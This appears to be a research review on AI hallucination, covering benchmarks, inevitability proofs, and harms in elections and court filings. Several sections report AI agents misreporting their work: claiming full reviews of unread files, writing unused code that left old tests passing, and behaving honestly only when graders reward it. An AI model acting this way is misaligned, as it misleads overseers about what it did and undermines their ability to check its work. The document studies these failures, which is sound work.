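|---|---|---|
| Lie | Canberra every time | Dishonest |
| Mistake | Sydney every time | Honest but inaccurate |
| Guess | A different city each time | No belief, so not a lie |

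Many hallucinations about obscure facts belong in the last row. Teaching a model to abstain instead of guessing might hardly change its MASK score.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. By that definition, a model that is only 10% sure of a name is honest when it gives the name, if it considers every other name less likely. The assured tone misleads the reader, but the definition doesn't cover tone. So the definition alone doesn't settle whether guessing belongs with the failures that alignment researchers worry about.

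### The case for treating guesses as misalignment

Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that hallucination is "a story about alignment". He imagines a student who has to write an essay on the cotton gin but knows nothing about it. The student could credit Thomas Edison and cite an invented historian called John Smith, with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Most students would be too embarrassed to try. A model has no shame, and its training rewards guessing even though its developers want useful advice.

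Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes the same argument with a military drone. If every soldier in its training data wore a hat, the drone might learn to shoot anyone in a hat, including a child, and better aim would only make it more dangerous. Similarly, a model can produce the words "I don't know" and may be able to tell when it is unsure, but it has learned to guess instead.

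A reader of that post objected that this makes any unwanted behavior an alignment problem, even an ordinary software bug. The reader thought the concept was worth having because it described a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as though it were hostile. The objection is fair, and the label doesn't determine where researchers should spend their time. Yudkowsky and Soares also call hallucination a misalignment, but they don't think their case depends on whether anyone fixes it.

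Both blogs make the stronger claim that internal patterns linked to deception become active when a model hallucinates. If so, a guess would be closer to a lie than it seems. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a related test on a small open model. He trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model's own real and fake citations, the same probe scored 0.43, no better than chance.

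A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.89 on citations from new questions. The model's internal activity therefore contains some sign that a citation is fake, but this sign differs from the one for ordinary false statements. Naboulsi cautions that this doesn't show the model knows the citation is fake. The result comes from only one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a general lie detector will catch hallucinations.

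### Agents that misreport their work

Alignment researchers have a clearer reason to worry when a model makes false claims about what it has just done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work on long, difficult tasks. He once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program didn't use them. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. The model described this in its report as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change he requested, the model said it had not.

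Greenblatt hasn't seen these models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He thinks they have learned to seek "apparent success", probably because training rewarded work that looked good when it was hard to check. He expects people to hand over much of alignment research to AI, and that research is especially hard to check. A model that makes poor work look good could then lead people to think a more powerful system is safe when it isn't.

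His account comes from unusually demanding use, but a larger test found similar behavior. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a job fit within each model's working memory. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

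More capable models from the same company were no less likely to mislead once they left a review incomplete. But the researchers designed the jobs to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so rates on everyday tasks may be much lower.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish such claims from hallucinations because the agent's own record shows which files it opened, so it doesn't need to recall an obscure fact. But some overselling may come from poor calibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which models inspected their finished work on 100 software tasks and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, and 22% of its solutions worked. An agent that overestimates its code may report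 that the code works without misrepresenting its own estimate. But such overestimation doesn't explain why an agent would claim to have read a file it never opened.

Greenblatt partly agrees with the skeptics about commercial incentives. In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work, and he recommends that safety researchers focus on those.

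### Whether guessing and misreporting share a cause

The same kind of training could cause both faults. Most benchmarks reward guessing, and a grader who sees only the final report may reward an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task as much as one that did finish. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats hallucination as a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to measure.

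Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, showed that one payoff rule can predict behavior in quite different tasks. In one, a model had to say whether a program was correct. Calling it correct always earned b points, because the reward didn't check that answer. Calling it buggy earned r points, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p when it tries, honesty about buggy programs should pay when

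pr > b.

One of their code models started with p at about 0.74. With r set to 1, rewarding "correct" with more than 0.74 should teach it to bluff. The same comparison applied to math problems, where "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward, and a model should stop trying to answer if that reward was too high. Across logic, code and math, honesty did not collapse by the end of any run with pr above b. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding valid answers before it learned to bluff.

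This is essentially Chow's rule for abstaining, applied to training. It shows that similar incentives can produce bluffing on code and excessive abstention on math. But Bottman and Oblomkov trained separate models for the two tasks, so it doesn't show that behavior learned on one carries over to the other.

Naboulsi's results on fake citations are more mixed. He tested twelve versions of open models, from before and after post-training, on 900 questions. Among post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fake citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer instead had a much smaller effect. He also trained a simple judge using only surface features of the citations. It rated post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, almost entirely because they contained more citations, so a careless grader could reward fabrication.

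However, most of the rise in fabrication had already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate sample answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. The models might also have invented citations simply because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

Evidence from inside models is also incomplete. *H-Neurons* (2025) amplified the neurons most associated with hallucination and found that models became more likely to accept false premises, agree with incorrect feedback and comply with harmful requests, which suggests a general tendency to go along with what the user wants. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original study didn't directly measure whether the same neurons matter across different sets of questions. The four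 tests in *H-Neurons* also didn't include reports about finished work.

### What result would settle the dispute

If the two faults share a cause, training against one might reduce the other. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did something close to this in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. Next, they gave it tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep that goal secret.

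Without the extra training, the model always denied having a secret goal. With it, the model nearly always admitted to one when asked directly, and very rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have. So training on simple factual errors changed the model's behavior in a very different setting. But the model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. The training also taught it only to admit things when asked, not to abstain or volunteer bad news. Greenblatt's agents typically admitted that their work was unfinished if he asked, but they lacked the habit of telling him unprompted.

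Other results suggest that such lessons may not carry over. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behavior in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents. OpenAI tried to fix o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody knows how those models would have behaved without the training, so this doesn't prove it was useless.

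A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers gave each version different beliefs about what its graders wanted. The late version broke promises in only 9% of cases when it believed graders rewarded honesty, but far more often when it believed they rewarded finishing the task. The early version's behavior depended much less on these beliefs.

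A decisive experiment would train several copies of one model in different ways. One copy would train on quiz questions with a penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain. Another would train on the same questions but earn points only for right answers. A third would train on ordinary chat, because *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that ordinary chat data can also produce high honesty scores. All three would then do review jobs like those of Smyth and colleagues and take the MASK test. Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse by training a model to report unfinished work and checking whether it guesses less on quizzes.

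The skeptics would have to reconsider if the copy trained to abstain admitted far more of its unfinished work than the other two, even when it believed that graders rewarded only apparent success. Alignment researchers could then use quiz answers, which are easy to check, to improve reports that are hard to check. If the copy only abstained more on quizzes, and the result held for several large models, researchers would do better to leave quizzes to companies and work directly on lying and misreporting. Hilton's argument that truthful chatbots are good practice could still hold in that case, since it requires the methods, rather than the trained habit, to carry over to more dangerous systems.

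## Whether the problem shrinks as models improve

If newer models make fewer confident errors anyway, an effort to reduce them now may be premature. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that hallucination would probably become less common as developers refined their methods. It also warned that simple remedies could fail unnoticed, because a model that can predict which claims its human graders are likely to check may learn to tell the truth only about those. Models have improved a great deal since then, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure used.

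### How the measures differ

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Besides accuracy, the test gives each model two results:

- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to an error penalty of 1.
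- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or only partly answered.

A hallucination rate of 81% therefore doesn't mean that 81% of answers are wrong. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all the questions.

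In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two figures means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In the table, its accuracy is assumed to be 45%.

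| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% accurate | Version 1.1 | 45% | 2% | 53% | 4% |

Fable has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini, but it also gives far more right answers. Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for errors. On these figures, Fable scores higher at penalties below about 3.5, and Gemini scores higher above that. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score lower than a program that always abstained.

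A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the new version, at 8%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Models have improved quickly on the test since it appeared. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and that the best scored 13. A year later, the best score is 67. The change in questions can't explain this rise, because removing the easy ones lowered most models' scores.

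### Which weaknesses have faded

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) asked how long published findings about language models stay true. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, then fitted a trend to each effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired, another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger.

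One finding that no longer held was that language models often invent references. In 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. Turner (2026) writes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, that the best current models invent no references or almost none. Two related faults, inventing the names of software packages and hallucinating about specialized subjects, weakened but did not disappear.

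Weaknesses that no longer appear in new models lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to the Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026). Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women lasted more than three years. The average excludes weaknesses that persist, so it understates how long a typical one lasts. About 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable in new models two years after publication.

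Flattery has grown only in some respects. Models' praise now depends more on the user's preferences than it did in the original study. But six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception no longer hold, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also found that adding "right?" to the end of a statement made older models more likely to endorse it and newer ones less likely, changing endorsement rates by up to 32 percentage points.

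Readers of the research literature may not notice such changes for some time. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Of those published in 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students did better than generative AI on some kinds of exam question, based on tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Someone who relies on published error rates will therefore tend to overestimate how often current models are wrong.

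A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total, however, because people also use the models more. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The number rose sharply as researchers took up language models, even though the models were improving. Many of those researchers must have used models that are now obsolete, so the figure for 2026 could be lower.

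### Long answers that need sources

Questions with a short, public answer are now fairly easy for a model that can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95% of SimpleQA's questions right, and about 3% of that test's official answers are wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question in the role of the user, so the tested model gives three answers in total.

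The model must cite a source for its factual claims. In law, research and medicine, an automated judge picks up to five claims from each answer, fetches the sources and reads them in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one. The table shows the hallucination rates of the two strongest models in the study.

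| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Opus on programming. It was much better at preventing invented sources than invented details. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the benchmark requires answers that don't change over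 time.

This is the sort of result one would expect from the 2023 warning. Anyone can find out in seconds whether a paper exists, but it took two postgraduate students around ten hours to check about 120 claims against their sources. Models have improved most where checking is quick. Fan and colleagues' simpler explanation is that titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details mostly appear only in its full text. Both could be true, and both imply that a fall in invented references overstates progress on errors that are harder to see.

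The rates in the table don't measure how often the models make false statements in ordinary use. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and half of the research questions come from papers with few citations. Without search, the models also had to cite sources from memory. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong. Both models date from late 2025. GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search averaged 59%, compared with 72% for GPT-5 a few months earlier, so the newest models may well do much better than Opus's 30% with search.

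Search also introduces errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on medical recommendations that experts had since reversed. Giving a model an outdated document could make it get a question wrong that it had answered correctly without any documents. In a long conversation, a model's earlier mistakes also become part of its input. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in HalluHard's first answers reappeared in later ones.

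### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A model can have a low average error rate and still be unreliable on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

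The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try but passed 86% of the groups on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% of the questions correct and 92% of the groups passed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91% of the questions correctly on a single try, only 7 points less than Astra, but passed 63% of the groups.

Some of this gap arises because small error rates add up over 16 answers. Astra got about 2.2% of single tries wrong, so if its errors fell at random, it would pass about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the groups. It passed far more because its errors cluster on the same questions, with about 2.1% of questions wrong on all four tries. This clustering is good for consistency, but it may make errors harder to catch by comparing a model's answers with each other. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong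 and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Most of the wrong answers also sounded confident. When Anthropic's models were wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second automated judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. Models refused to commit to any answer in only 4% of wrong attempts.

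Few of these confident falsehoods come from gaps in knowledge. About 73% were mistakes in reading an image, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce those mistakes. It raised the share of groups that Gemini 4 Carbon passed from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. In another 8% of wrong tries, the model accepted a false premise or gave the answer to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed a key detail.

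The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The volunteers who tried the original version of each question also made mistakes, getting 91% right. Still, a business that wants to automate a simple task will care more about whether the model gets it right every time than about its average score.

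### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that hallucination can never disappear, however much models improve. They treat both a model and the truth as functions that take a question and return an answer, and say the model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the true one. They prove that no model can learn every truth function that a computer could calculate, so a model used for problems of every kind must sometimes hallucinate.

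Proofs like this typically use a diagonal argument. The argument starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. It then constructs a truth function that differs from model 1's answer on question 1, model 2's answer on question 2, and so on. If model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, for example, the truth is "no". Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, however long the list is.

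The theorem counts any difference from the truth as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts too. If model 7 declines to answer question 7, the proof still holds, even though the reply contains nothing false. The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a much weaker conclusion than that every model must produce falsehoods.

A program that looked up answers in a database of verified facts, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense, but it would be of limited use. No model can, in every possible case, abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong, so a model that avoids falsehoods entirely also has to give up some right answers. Xu and colleagues extend their argument to models with limited computing time, which can't solve problems that take longer. But these models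 could also abstain, by reporting that they ran out of time.

The proof also doesn't show how often the difficult questions come up. A model that failed only at multiplying numbers with more than a million digits would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that some hallucinations are formally unavoidable but deny that this explains the errors people meet in practice. The bound based on facts that appear only once in the training text does concern practical error rates, but it covers only pretrained models. None of these results sets a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot that can search and abstain.

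### Knowledge, search and abstention

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, looks things up or declines to answer more often. AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, so its figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of knowing more and declining more often.

The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% with GPT-5 to 12% with Claude Fable 5.2. It would have been 17% with Fable's accuracy and GPT-5's hallucination rate, and 35% with GPT-5's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for between 23 and 32 points of the 37-point drop, depending on which change is counted first. The result is reversed for Gemini 4 Carbon if its accuracy is 45%, since abstention then accounts for at least 42 of the 47 points by which it improves on GPT-5. The comparison is crude because the models come from different companies and GPT-5 answered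 an older, easier set of questions.

Search helps most with facts that are easy to find. GPT-5 answers 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly on its own and 95% with reasoning and search. On HalluHard, search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, a larger reduction than the difference between the smallest GPT-5 model (85%) and the largest (72%).

Models seem to gain knowledge as they get larger and better, and companies want to build such models anyway. When xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its enormous size might be the reason. Models do not become more cautious as reliably. In late 2025, Anthropic ranked high because of its low hallucination rates, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy. A year later, Anthropic has the most accurate model and Google has the two with the lowest hallucination rates.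 This quick reversal suggests that how readily a model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

Research on small models supports this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether ten open models leaned towards answering or abstaining just before they wrote the first word. This leaning differed clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which was which. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later components that pushed towards abstaining were often too weak to reverse it. A small add-on program trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often. Larger models in the same family were generally better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but the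 paper cites other evaluations in which neither size nor longer reasoning reliably led models to abstain.

As models learn more, the cases that remain may also be the hardest. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones, probably because they had seen some trace of the obscure ones in training. Today's obscure facts may become familiar to later models, but there will always be others that a model has only partly learned.

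### Whether it happened without deliberate effort

Much of the improvement required work aimed at this problem. Companies had to connect their models to search engines and train them to use the results. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini had a lower error rate because it declined to answer more often, not because it gave more correct answers.

The Stanford study can't show what would have happened without such work. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so developers had probably heard of the weaknesses and had a reason to fix them. A fairer test of whether weaknesses disappear by themselves would track weaknesses that nobody had publicized.

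Three of the findings became stronger while models were improving at almost everything else. Models now match their praise more closely to the user's preference, favor their own answers more strongly when judging them against other models' answers, and pick random numbers less evenly. Few customers would complain about any of these faults, and many people enjoy praise. Three examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the view that companies fix the faults their customers dislike. If that view is right, invented references were always likely to disappear early, while a wrong detail attributed to a real source could last much longer because most readers will never look it up.

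## Whether errors in everyday use stay harmless

People who would prioritize high-stakes uses can accept unnoticed errors elsewhere if those errors do little harm. But many small errors may add up. People also ask general chatbots serious questions, and tools made for ordinary use can end up in courts and hospitals.

### Small errors in large numbers

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and that about 24% of messages asked for information. That is roughly 600 million requests for information a day. If 1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 6 million wrong answers a day. If one in 10,000 of those did serious harm, there would be 600 harmful answers a day, but if one in a million did, there would be six. The number of messages is measured, but the error rate and the share of harmful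 errors are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

A large number of errors doesn't by itself mean that a model should abstain more. Heavier use also produces more right answers, so the confidence a model should need before answering doesn't change. But research that reduces errors becomes more valuable. Suppose an everyday error wastes one cent's worth of the user's time. Six million such errors a day would cost about $22 million a year, so a method that halved them would be worth about $11 million a year, even though no single user would notice much difference.

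The threshold does rise if an error also harms people other than the user, like the tenants in the elevator example. Those people could include anyone who later comes across the falsehood.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that everyday errors cause wider harm. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry most about subtle mistakes. A slightly wrong date, for example, could pass from a chatbot into a student's essay, then onto a web page, and then into another model's training data. They expect such mistakes to degrade knowledge over time and make it more uniform, which would threaten science, education and what they call "shared social truth" in democracies. In a summary by the University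 of Oxford (2024), Wachter says that current incentives encourage developers to limit their liability and maximize profit instead of making models more truthful.

Researchers have measured only the first part of this process. Yin's estimate of almost 147,000 invented references in scientific papers from 2025 shows that falsehoods from language models enter the permanent record, but not that scientists now believe more false things. The gradual decline of shared knowledge is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by taking a sample of invented references and counting how many later papers repeat them, or by giving heavy and light chatbot users the same knowledge test every year.

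Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. Unlike in an ordinary conversation, the model had been instructed to argue against the theory. Still, the result means that chatbots' overall effect on shared knowledge could be good or bad.

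### Whether accuracy is the right remedy

Even people who accept the warning about careless speech may doubt that more accurate models are the answer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate leave old harms in place or create new ones. They observe that AI companies and data protection authorities in Britain and several EU countries treat improving accuracy as the main way to address hallucination.

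They argue in part that users check a system less when it seems more authoritative, so a more accurate model may leave them no safer, as Evans and colleagues conceded. But this effect has a limit. If missed errors used to mislead a user in 1% of answers, a new version that gets only 0.5% wrong leaves her better off even if she stops checking altogether.

The other part is about faults that an accuracy test misses. A chatbot can create what Li and colleagues call a "consensus illusion" by presenting one view as though everyone held it. It can also flatter the user, or simplify a subject until the answer misleads. These faults are a good reason not to judge a model by accuracy alone, but they hardly justify tolerating false statements. The paper doesn't measure how often they occur. It recommends adding other safeguards without opposing greater accuracy. One is having models express uncertainty,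 which many people who want fewer confident falsehoods also support.

### Serious questions put to general chatbots

Many questions to general chatbots already have high stakes. Chatterji and colleagues put about 6% of ChatGPT messages in a category covering health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which would be about a billion messages a week. Most are probably harmless, but some are questions about symptoms and medicines. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but those asking about lower-profile contests, such as races for judge, were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote.

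A developer can recognize a question about medicine or voting, but harmful errors can also appear in answers to questions that don't look risky. Li and colleagues cite the case of a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It made up a story that he had murdered his children. In another case, ChatGPT put an American law professor on a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. Extra checks on only medical and legal questions would probably have missed both errors.

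Voting is a useful test because the questions look like trivia, but a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote, and nobody can correct the mistake after the polls close. Before the November 2026 elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions to ask about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

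Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of AI platforms' answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, so fewer than half of the errors were likely to matter much. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

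NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, any inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

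Other tests in the same period gave different rates, partly because they counted different things:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.
- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false.
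- States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

In nearly 1,000 answers, the two services that States United tested sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A link to that site is easy to include, and a voter who follows it can catch an error before it matters. None of these tests measured how many people acted on a wrong answer, so the number of lost votes is unknown. Still, developers who tolerate guesses in a general chatbot would have to make an exception for voting, and the error rates suggest that some had not done so effectively.

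### From chatbots to court filings

ChatGPT was a general chatbot when lawyers began using it for legal research. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

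The publicity didn't stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. The worldwide total was 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 in November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

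Separate national counts also found many cases. Law360 Canada (2026) found 7 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) had listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 2026.

Penalties have grown in the worst cases but remain modest in most. The largest against an American lawyer is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court treated a quiet attempt to delete the fake cases as a coverup. The median is $3,000 among the 158 American entries involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they first corrected the filing.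 Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people representing themselves. Many use a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer, so they are the least able to recognize a false statement about the law.

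The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the recent figures may still rise, because some cases are probably added after the quarter they belong to. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter so far.

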